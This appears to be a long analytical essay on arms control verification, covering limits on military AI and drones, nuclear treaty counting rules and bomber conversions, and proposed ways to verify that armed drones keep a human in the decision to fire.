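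Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because the signs that a system is military are hidden in its code, and because so many weapons and commercial products will use AI that states will not let outsiders examine it. They suggest that states manage behavior instead of limiting what others possess, and watch for the effects of actions. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar option, rules for how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships, though software updates are a problem there too.

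This verdict on AI does not directly contradict the case for hardware limits, because those limits would apply to a drone's body and not to its AI. The case is damaged more by Vaynman and Volpe's placing of drones since 2006 in the dead zone, because many military models look the same as civilian ones. Inspectors would have to rely on weapon fittings, which on a small drone may be only the clip that Altmann mentions. Computer chips pose a similar problem, since a quick classification in Vaynman and Volpe's appendix lists semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian. The appendix also describes how Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had to separate machine tools for weapons from those for general use. Many tools could do both jobs, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

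### What inspections expose

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine the secrecy problem with a mathematical model of two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But if it also reveals where the inspected state is weak, the monitoring state may gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would save money by having one.

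Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. The country had ended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It was most reluctant to open sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The link between the palaces and the obstruction is well documented, but the claim about the war is a strong one because the war had several causes.

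Between the world wars, Britain had reason to resist inspections because its navy's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal this to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

These cases show that inspectors must be able to check the hardware without learning much else, in addition to being able to see it. Limits on large warships met this condition in the 1920s because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction from outside the shipyard. Instruments can sometimes help meet it too. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, negotiators agreed on a sensor for one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

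### Conversion time and warning time

A limit gives other states time to react only if a violator needs a long time to get around it. The margin is simple to calculate:

warning time = conversion time − time to detection − time to respond

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival needs 90 days to detect a violation and another 60 days to respond, for instance by deploying defenses. If a forbidden conversion takes 200 days, the response is ready on day 150, 50 days before the conversion is finished. If the conversion is a software update that takes one day, the rival is exposed to the forbidden system for 149 days before its response is ready.

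Physical changes do not always take long enough either. If fitting a weapon to a small drone takes two hours, twenty technicians working eight hours a day could arm 1,000 drones in twelve and a half days.

| Illustrative conversion | Conversion time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a large aircraft or missile | 200 days | 50 days |
| Fitting weapons to 1,000 small drones | 12.5 days | None: the response is 137.5 days late |
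| Updating software | 1 day | None: the response is 149 days late |

However, arming twice as many drones takes twice as much labor, while a software update can go to 2,000 machines almost as quickly as to 1,000. Arming them also requires explosives and storage, which a rival might notice in fewer than 90 days.

The interwar powers saw the same contrast between ships and aircraft. Large warships took years to build, so other navies would have had plenty of time to discover a violation and react. But factories for civilian aircraft could switch quickly to military production, and the powers never agreed on limits for air forces. Engineers can sometimes lengthen conversion time by making a removed capability hard to restore, as the United States did when it converted some B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use.

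A violator can prepare physical changes in advance, just as it can finish software before an inspection. If a state makes weapon mounts and trains technicians before it modifies any drones, only the last few days of work break a rule about drones, so conversion time should start when that work does.

Coe and Vaynman raise a deeper objection, because in their model an agreement can survive even when cheating is fast and the response is slow. Leaving out the discount for future gains, their condition for cheating not to pay is:

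[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for keeping the agreement, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails but monitoring reveals it. Faster arming means a higher λ, which calls for better monitoring.

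Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement is always possible if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else. A state that cheats will arm quickly and its rival will respond slowly, but the same would have happened with no agreement, so the rival has lost nothing by signing. Long conversion times therefore help but are not strictly necessary. The monitoring condition is hard to meet, and software on a weapon is close to the worst case for it. The reasoning also assumes that the rival's defenses are no weaker than they would have been with no agreement. A country that had disbanded its anti-drone units because of the agreement would be worse off than one that had never signed.

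A government may also take much longer to respond than its military needs. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on known violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If the United States took a year to decide, even a 200-day conversion would leave no warning time. States do respond to violations, at least when they are already at war. Lamberth and Scharre cite research by the political scientist James D. Morrow on 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did so in response. In peacetime, an easily visible violation might be harder for a government to ignore, but the government could still choose not to act.

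### Substitutes for the limited equipment

A rule that names one piece of equipment encourages people to use another. Before the First World War, states banned using projectiles to spread poison gas. In 1915, at the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters, a method Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowed. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had a milder version of this problem. According to Coe and Vaynman, the treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, but the great powers kept arming in other ways.

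The substitute for computing power is often a better method. Lamberth and Scharre report that from 2012 to 2021 the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. A group that obtains a published or stolen model also needs far less computing power than the group that trained it.

Lawmakers can respond by describing the affordance more broadly, so that a rule covers every means of spreading gas, not just shells. Lamberth and Scharre observe that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. But a broader description also covers more harmless equipment, and it may depend on the equipment's purpose, which an inspector cannot see. A rule about purpose can still work. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently,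 without limiting a laser's power, and Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. It may have been easy to keep, since they also find that arms control works best for weapons that armies do not especially value.

A limit on hardware can help even when substitutes exist, and how much it helps depends on how much worse they are. If the next best way of spreading gas kills a tenth as many people, a ban on the best way still prevents most of the deaths. But banning only military drones achieves little if a hobby drone with a homemade clip works nearly as well. Engineers can often test how well a substitute works before lawmakers settle the wording of a rule.

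### The cost of over-inclusion

A limit on equipment is worth its cost if the harm it avoids exceeds the losses to lawful users. Per machine, the expected harm avoided is:

chance of misuse × harm per misuse × share of misuse that the limit prevents

As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose owners misuse 0.1% of the machines of some type, each misuse causes $1 million of harm, and a limit would prevent half of the misuses. The expected harm avoided is 0.001 × $1,000,000 × 0.5, or $500 per machine. The limit is worthwhile if it costs lawful users less than $500 per machine on average, including both the expense of complying and the value of anything they can no longer do. For a million machines, the limit would prevent 500 of 1,000 misuses and should cost at most $500 million.

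A $40 speed limiter would easily pass this test, but banning the machine would fail it if the machine is worth $5,000 to a farmer with no good alternative. If owners misused only one machine in 10,000, the limit would be worth $50 per machine.

The other premises affect the calculation through the share prevented. That share falls when violators have good substitutes, when they can quickly convert a permitted machine into a prohibited one, or when inspectors cannot tell permitted machines from prohibited ones. A regulator will overestimate the share if they take it from a manufacturer's demonstration in which nobody tries to get around the limit.

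The formula is less useful for rare catastrophes. If each machine had a one-in-ten-million chance of being misused to cause $100 billion of harm, a limit that halved the risk would be worth $5,000 per machine. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would be worth only $50. Nobody can measure probabilities that small from experience, so people can use the formula to identify their disagreement but not to settle it. The formula also averages costs across users, although $400 per machine may be trivial for a film studio and ruinous for a volunteer search team.

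In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme case of over-inclusion, in which the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all civilian and military motor vehicles. Such a ban would have slowed the creation of mechanized armies and been easy to check, since nobody would have had to tell an army truck from a delivery truck. It would also have deprived every signatory's economy of cars, trucks and tractors. Their model leaves out agreements in which states give up civilian benefits to make military limits easier to monitor, and they call for more research on them. A ban on small armed drones would sacrifice far fewer civilian benefits, because farmers and photographers could keep their unarmed ones. But those unarmed drones also make a violation quick and hard to detect.

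### Defenses outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor take a different view of where protection should come from, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

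They therefore want defenses mainly downstream, where attackers use what a model produces. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A DNA synthesis company's checks on its orders are also a downstream defense. Older branches of engineering already work similarly. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on the most advanced AI models usually considers dangers apart from any specific use.

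Like those who want to limit hardware, Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the model to behave well. But they favor downstream defenses, which strengthen what an attacker would target, over limits on what the AI system has. They are skeptical of thresholds for the computing power used in training, a kind of hardware limit, and think policymakers settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". Their example of the emails also shows that over-inclusion is not unique to hardware limits. To be sure that a model could not help a bioterrorist, they write, its developer would have to make it refuse all help with bioengineering.

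The persuasion experiments pose a problem for this view, because the downstream defense against persuasion would have to be the reader's judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on the audience. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues more generally in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

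Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. This limitation matters more for an agent that acts on its own. An email filter can stop a criminal's message, but it can't stop an agent that already has the password to a company's database from deleting the wrong records, which the company could prevent by withholding the password.

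Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that downstream defenses place a great burden on the rest of society. The choice between the two approaches is therefore partly about who should bear the burden. A limit on drones puts it on drone owners, while nets over a power station put it on the station's owner and customers.

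## Counting what can be seen: nuclear arms control

A spy satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the nuclear warheads under the missile's nose cone. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators therefore limited equipment visible to satellites, such as silos, submarines and bombers. They agreed on rules that assigned each item a number of warheads or a type of mission.

Most of these rules come from three agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and START I in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. SALT II never entered into force because the US Senate did not approve it, but it has the most explicit rules for look-alike equipment with different capabilities. Each side was to check the other with "national technical means", which are satellites, radars and other intelligence equipment operated from outside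 the other's territory. In the treaty text, which The American Presidency Project published as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, both sides also promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately conceal weapons from it.

### The type rule

In 1970, the United States began fielding missiles with several reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Each could strike a separate target, and the Soviet Union soon fielded similar missiles. SALT II would have limited each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. This lower limit was hard to verify because a missile with three warheads can look the same from outside as a missile with one.

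The negotiators agreed to count missiles and launchers by type, under rules explained in the agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). If a missile type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if other test flights had carried only one. A launcher that had contained or fired such a missile counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, and so did every other launcher of the same type, except those for tests and training. All launchers in two named Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted as multiple-warhead launchers. Any launcher built or converted later had to have external features that showed which kind it was.

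A country with 300 silos of one type could thus add all 300 to its count of multiple-warhead launchers with a single test flight. It could not lower the count by saying that most of them held the single-warhead version. The rule worked because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a missile that has never flown, and because a long-range missile test is very hard to hide from radar and satellites.

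### Attributed warheads and throw-weight

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Officials calculated the total number of missile warheads by multiplying the number of deployed missiles of each type by the number of warheads attributed to that type. For existing missiles, the two governments wrote the attributed number into the treaty documents. For a new missile, it was the largest number of reentry vehicles counted in any flight test. The count included each time the missile carried out the steps for releasing a reentry vehicle, even if it released nothing, so a country could not keep its number low by testing a missile with some reentry vehicles missing.

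A country could still have tested a powerful new missile with one small warhead and added others later. START I guarded against this with a minimum based on throw-weight. SALT II had defined throw-weight as the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and its decoys and other aids for getting past defenses. The minimum was the nearest whole number below:

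0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type

Suppose a hypothetical missile had a throw-weight of 3,500 kilograms and had been tested only with a single reentry vehicle of 300 kilograms. Dividing 40 percent of the throw-weight, or 1,400 kilograms, by 300 gives about 4.7, so each missile of this type would count as at least four warheads. The minimum applied to new single-warhead missiles and to new missiles that reused an existing multiple-warhead front section. For a fundamentally new front section, the two sides would have had to negotiate.

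START I also capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ballistic missiles at 3,600 metric tons. This was close to a pure hardware limit because it applied regardless of what the missiles carried. A government that secretly added warheads would still have been limited by what its missiles could lift.

The numbers for bombers were much further from reality. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. A B-52H, the current model of the main American bomber, can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, according to Scappatura and Tanter (2026) in *After New START*, so a hundred of them would have counted as 1,000 warheads while having room for 2,000. Bombers take hours to reach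 their targets and crews can turn back, so negotiators worried about them less than about missiles and deliberately undercounted them.

A country that wanted to lower the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile usually had to change the hardware. For the American Minuteman III, and for any other type that lost more than two attributed warheads, START I required the country to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one. Land-based missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, so inspectors had only one number to check for that type at each base.

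New START counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of attributing a fixed number to each missile type. This required closer access than satellites provide. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts opened its front section and let them count the objects inside, which were covered to hide their design.

### Observable differences

Aircraft posed a different problem, because one airframe can serve several missions. The Soviet Union used some of its Myasishchev bombers as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Under SALT II, every airplane of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, visible to the other side's national technical means, that indicated the airplane could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

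The difference between a tanker and a bomber had to be visible and had to affect whether the aircraft could drop bombs. Painting "TANKER" on a bomber would leave it able to drop bombs, while removing its bomb-release electronics would disable it in a way no satellite could detect. Removing the bomb bay doors and building a fuel tank into the space could satisfy both conditions. The aircraft's owner had to make the required changes, and the rival did not have to prove that a suspicious tanker was really a bomber. The Soviet Union agreed to modify its 31 Myasishchev tankers in this way within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

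The negotiators also made exceptions. Existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles needed only an "externally observable" difference from those that did, whether or not it affected what they could carry. Such a difference is a label, and its value depends on the owner applying it honestly. The negotiators also exempted the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber, from the bomber count by name, without requiring any modification.

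### Cruise missiles

Cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft with wings and a jet engine, strained these methods more than any other weapon. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes a new American family of cruise missiles whose air-, sea- and ground-launched versions shared an engine and guidance system. The sea-launched version was just over 20 feet long, small enough for a torpedo tube, and had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests. An observer could not reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead by looking at it, watching its test flights or noting what launched it.

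A missile's range is hard to judge because it depends on how the space inside is divided between fuel and warhead, a trade-off that also complicates export rules. A test flight can end with fuel left in the tank, so a missile that has flown 500 kilometers may be able to fly 2,500. A conventional warhead can also fit in the same casing as a nuclear one.

SALT II set a range threshold of 600 kilometers. It defined a missile's range as the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it had flown in tests. If one missile could exceed 600 kilometers, all missiles of its type counted as able to do so, except shorter-range versions with a distinguishable external design. The legal definition was clear, but a country could still leave its rival unsure of a missile's true range by keeping test flights short.

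SALT II's negotiators avoided the question of whether a cruise missile's warhead was nuclear or conventional. The treaty's definition covered any cruise missile that delivered a weapon, so conventional missiles counted along with nuclear ones. The extra restrictions applied to the two countries' armed forces, which had agreed to them.

They also had to separate cruise missiles from unarmed drones, since both are pilotless aircraft with wings. An unarmed drone was exempt only if its external design distinguished it from a cruise missile. Once either side tested or deployed a drone to deliver weapons, every drone of that type counted as a weapon. Neither side could convert unarmed drones into long-range cruise missiles.

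START I presumed that any long-range air-launched cruise missile was nuclear if its type was first tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988. A later type could count as conventional, but only if the government built it to be visibly distinguishable from the nuclear ones.

### Converting the B-52

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers from February 2018. To meet the limits without scrapping aircraft, the United States converted some B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. According to Scappatura and Tanter, the work began by September 2015 and finished by March 2017. It covered 41 aircraft, of which 30 remain in active service, ten are in storage and one was destroyed in an accident.

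The modifications were small. *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, quotes a 2018 letter in which Russian officials listed what American technicians had done. The technicians removed the switch that uses a code to enable nuclear weapons, along with its interconnection box, and blocked the switch's place with a plate. They also removed cable connectors and capped the wire bundles. Before the work started, the general in charge of the bombers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change was "basically going to be a box" that outsiders could see, so they could tell which aircraft the Air Force had modified. TWZ reports that the nuclear-capable aircraft are now easy to recognize by a pair of antennas on the rear fuselage.

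In SALT II's terms, the antennas are an externally observable difference. They identify the aircraft that the Air Force has converted, but they are weak evidence that a converted aircraft could not carry a nuclear missile. On February 5, 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it could not confirm that the converted bombers, and some converted launch tubes on submarines, were unable to use nuclear weapons. Scappatura and Tanter explain that inspectors had been able to watch the agreed procedure but could not see for themselves that it was irreversible.

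Russia had political reasons to accuse the United States, but American officials later supported its technical point. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). That is small compared with the roughly $21 billion the Air Force is spending on upgrading the B-52 fleet, a figure from *B-52 Bomber* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. An official in the B-52 program office called the restoration work "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot whom Scappatura and Tanter quote, said the conversions had been "a hedge against future uncertainty", which suggests that they were meant to be reversible.

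Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said restoring the aircraft would cost a great deal of money and could disrupt the other upgrades. Each B-52 goes to a repair depot about once every four years, and Albon reported that managers usually set the depot's schedule two years ahead. Converting all 30 aircraft during routine maintenance would therefore take years, even though the work on each one may be quick. The Air Force could presumably move faster in an emergency.

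The aircraft would also need missiles. The 46 bombers that kept their nuclear role can carry 920 nuclear cruise missiles, and all 76 active bombers could carry 1,520. Scappatura and Tanter estimate that about 500 missiles are assigned to the fleet. Until the United States makes more, converting the other 30 aircraft would spread the same missiles over more bombers without adding any warheads.

### The end of New START

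On-site inspections under New START stopped well before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump let the treaty lapse without accepting. In April 2026, General Andrew Gebara, the U.S. Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, told Congress that for the first time in over 50 years, no formal agreement limited the two countries' nuclear forces (Gebara, 2026, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*).

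After the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told TWZ that it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President" and could also put multiple warheads back on the Minuteman III. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*, the 400 deployed missiles each carry one warhead but are designed to hold up to three. Filling every missile would add 800 warheads, although TWZ notes that at least some missiles would first need new hardware to release more than one.

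In December 2024, Congress had already passed a law allowing, but not requiring, the Air Force to convert the bombers back, starting within 30 days of New START's end and finishing by December 31, 2029. It is unclear whether anyone has since ordered the conversion. When the head of Global Strike Command discussed the B-52 in April 2026, he focused on engines, radar and spare parts and did not mention reconversion (Davis, 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). In June, *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (Liang, 2026) still put the number of nuclear-certified aircraft at about 42 of 76. The 13 upgrade programs that GAO described in July did not include reconversion, though GAO's list omitted newer programs. In September, *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos* (Sputnik Brasil, 2026) reported that the command had announced a return to full nuclear capability. Sputnik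 is a Russian state outlet, and its report relied on an unnamed American magazine and gave no start date for the work.

### Converting the B-1

The United States went further with another bomber, the B-1. Under START I, it first had to show that the B-1 could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) describes how technicians covered most of the joints where external missile racks, called pylons, would attach. They glued the covers on with metal epoxy and then riveted or bolted them, which the two sides called a "process equivalent to welding". A fixed wall inside the aircraft also made the weapons bay too small for the missile. When the replacement of some covers became an issue, the United States offered to explain its procedure and let inspectors look at every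 B-1 at its bases.

Technicians later removed the B-1's remaining nuclear equipment. Pawlyk's *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* reports that they modified the attachment points so that nuclear pylons would no longer fit, cut the arming wires out of the weapons bays and destroyed the pylons. They converted the last aircraft in 2011, and Russian inspectors then visited a B-1 base every year.

Even this conversion could be reversed. "Anything is possible with money and time," an arms control analyst at Global Strike Command told Pawlyk. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, thought that restoring nuclear weapons to the B-1 would cost relatively little. The larger expense would be equipment to penetrate enemy air defenses, at least $2 billion to $3 billion. Two months after New START expired, Gebara still described the B-1 as non-nuclear and expected it to retire in the mid-2030s. The conversion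 may have lasted partly because the Air Force had little reason to undo it.

The restrictions did not cover software. Several years after the last conversion, the Air Force prepared the B-1 to carry a new conventional anti-ship missile that can find and track targets by itself. According to an officer quoted by Pawlyk, this took a software update but no physical change to the aircraft.

### Absent, disabled or switched off

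Regulators can use the difference between the two bombers to classify equipment in any machine. Equipment is *absent* if the owner would have to make or buy a substantial part to use it. It is *disabled* if the owner has disconnected, blocked or removed something small and left the rest in place. It is *switched off* if all the hardware is in place and only a setting or missing software prevents its use.

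| Condition | Example | What an inspector can see | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The B-1's nuclear pylons | The part is missing and nothing can hold it | New parts and major repair work |
| Disabled | Nuclear wiring on a converted B-52 | Some connections are missing or capped | Small parts and a depot visit |
| Switched off | The B-1's anti-ship role before the update | Almost nothing | A software upload |

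The categories overlap, because the B-52's code switch is absent, but it is a small part, the Air Force knows how to reinstall it, and the aircraft can still carry the missile. An inspector therefore has to ask how hard the missing part is to replace and whether the owner keeps spares. START I required the destruction of old warhead platforms, which reduced what a violator could retrieve from storage. A computer manufacturer has the same choice with Wi-Fi and can leave out the radio, disconnect its antenna or turn the radio off in the settings.

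### Limits of the comparison with AI

Nuclear treaties applied to very few parties. Two governments negotiated SALT II, and each had weapons that the other wanted to limit. Adding even a third party has proved difficult. TWZ reports that the United States wants China in any new agreement and that China has repeatedly refused. Rules for AI equipment would have to cover many more governments, as well as companies and individual buyers.

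The weapons limited by treaty, such as silo-based missiles and heavy bombers, also had few civilian uses, so limits that were too broad mostly restricted conventional military missions. The main exception was space launch, which uses similar rockets. SALT II exempted launchers for space vehicles and prohibited turning them into missile launchers. Most cameras, motors and computer chips do harmless work, so a similar rule for them would exempt more items than it limited.

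Slow production made the counting possible. The United States built 744 B-52s and received the last one in 1962, according to GAO. Under START I, a new silo entered the count when builders finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. Satellites can observe construction on that scale for months. By contrast, Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024, or several thousand a day, each small enough to fit in a car.

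A type rule for armed drones could count every drone of a model as autonomous once any of them had attacked without a human decision. It would also be harder to apply than the missile rule, because missiles have to be tested in the open sky, where rivals can see them. Programmers can test targeting software on recorded video or in a simulator, so rivals might not see it work until it is used in an attack.

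## Weapons that can be remotely controlled or autonomous

A treaty could forbid autonomous weapons and still allow remotely controlled ones, but the same drone can be either, depending on its software. Inspecting the software is not enough, because the owner can load another version after the inspectors leave. Researchers have proposed five ways to deal with this: banning all armed uncrewed vehicles, inspecting only the parts that fire, fixing the permitted code in a circuit that nobody can rewrite, recording every attack and checking the records later, or examining captured drones.

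Most of these would need an exception for last-second defenses such as the Phalanx, an American naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would allow such systems only under human supervision and never against human targets.

### Banning every armed uncrewed vehicle

Altmann regards a complete ban, covering remotely controlled as well as autonomous weapons, as the best solution for both international security and verification. Inspectors would not have to determine what the software does. Gubrud and Altmann expected such a ban to be straightforward to check by visiting military sites, because most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew and so look different from piloted ones. A state could cheat by storing weapons apart from unarmed drones and attaching them when a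 war began, which would be slow and conspicuous with large aircraft but quick with small ones.

A complete ban on weapons that can be remotely controlled or autonomous would deprive armies of every remotely controlled weapon, including those that people operate lawfully. By 2024, around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft and about 30 developed or built their own, and Altmann concluded that a complete ban was no longer realistic. Altmann thought states might still agree to ban only autonomous weapons, because their armies did not yet depend on them, but that this opportunity could be gone within a few years.

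Lamberth and Scharre's narrower ban on small armed drones would not cover large aircraft, but it would prohibit a weapon that Russia and Ukraine use widely. Kallenborn wrote in March 2025 that each country had built and fielded more than a million drones.

### Inspecting only the parts that fire

Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors do not need to see all of a weapon's software. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing, often with their own programs. The state that owns the drone would open some subsystems, called verification zones, to inspectors. It could keep the rest secret as quarantine zones, which inspectors would assume contain AI.

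The inspector then traces the firing command back to its source. The drone fails if the command could come from a quarantine zone, because AI might have sent it, and passes if the command can come only from an open zone that leads to a human operator. The firmest separation is an air gap, where the secret computer has no connection to the weapon. Otherwise, a short program called a checkpoint can control what passes between the zones. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the order to fire.

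Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current weapons may be too interconnected to divide this way, so states would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new models. Checkpoints might also slow a weapon down, and greater openness could help hackers.

The method suits large aircraft, whose bomb racks or missile rails are separate from their flight controls. It works poorly for one-way attack drones, because they attack by steering into their targets and exploding. Their open zone would therefore have to include the camera, guidance computer and flight controls, which are among the parts an army most wants to hide.

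A human order to fire also provides little human control if the operator knows only what the AI has reported. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors can trace a command to a button, but they can't determine from the wiring what the person pressing it will know.

A quicker inspection would look only for chips designed for AI and check whether they connect to the weapon. States might accept this more readily, since inspecting a circuit board reveals less than inspecting the code. Mittelsteadt expects large autonomous weapons to need such chips, because ordinary processors often run AI more slowly, but concedes that they may be enough for small drones. This weakens Kallenborn's view that a missing AI chip is strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. Mittelsteadt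 recommends the chip search only as a "first pass" to identify weapons that need closer inspection.

An inspector could detect later changes to the firing code by keeping a hash of it, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common formula turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The inspector can compute the hash again at the next visit and compare the two without taking the code away.

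A different hash at the second visit would reveal that the code had been updated, but the same hash would show only that the approved code was present at both visits. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests fitting the drone with a device that periodically computes and broadcasts the hash, or with a sensor that monitors radiation from the drone's circuits as they run. The device would need its own protected access to the running program, because an owner might try to make it hash an unused copy of the approved code while the drone ran something else.

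### Fixing the permitted code in a circuit

Lamberth and Scharre suggest using read-only memory or a single-purpose chip, which would prevent any software updates. Armies are unlikely to accept this for all of a drone's software, because they have to revise navigation and radio programs as the enemy's jamming changes. They are more likely to accept it for a small gate between the drone's computer and its trigger.

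Such a gate could use digital signatures. The operator's console holds a secret key and signs each firing command with it. The gate holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The gate completes the firing circuit only if the command's signature is valid and its serial number is new. The serial number prevents the drone's computer from replaying an old command. New targeting software therefore could not fire the weapon without a new signed command from the console.

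Inspectors would have to confirm that the gate is the approved chip and that no other wire reaches the trigger, perhaps by taking apart a few drones chosen at random. An owner could swap in a look-alike chip afterward, or copy the secret key into the drone's own computer without leaving a visible trace. A console that creates the key inside a tamper-resistant chip and never releases it would make copying difficult. Even then, a program could operate the console, so a valid signature would show which console sent the command but not that a person decided to send it.

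Engineers would need to check the gate's logic thoroughly before manufacture because nobody can update the chip afterward, and the logic is simple enough for them to do so. On a one-way drone, the gate could control when the explosive is armed. If arming lapsed after 30 seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour could travel about 830 meters with a live charge after the operator's last command. Within that distance, the drone could still choose a target by itself.

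### Recording each attack and checking it later

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme requires evidence, for each attack, that a person ordered it. An international body, the treaty implementing organization, would hold enough information to detect a forged record but not enough to learn military secrets. The scheme has six steps:

1. As the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the control station records the video on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
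2. A "glass box" at the control station, whose hardware and software are open to inspection, computes a hash of this record and adds the time of the order.
3. Another glass box on the weapon detects the shot or launch and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time stamp over the communication link to the box on the weapon.
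5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and time stamps from both boxes. The state keeps the full records.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organization requests the full records of certain attacks, computes their hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

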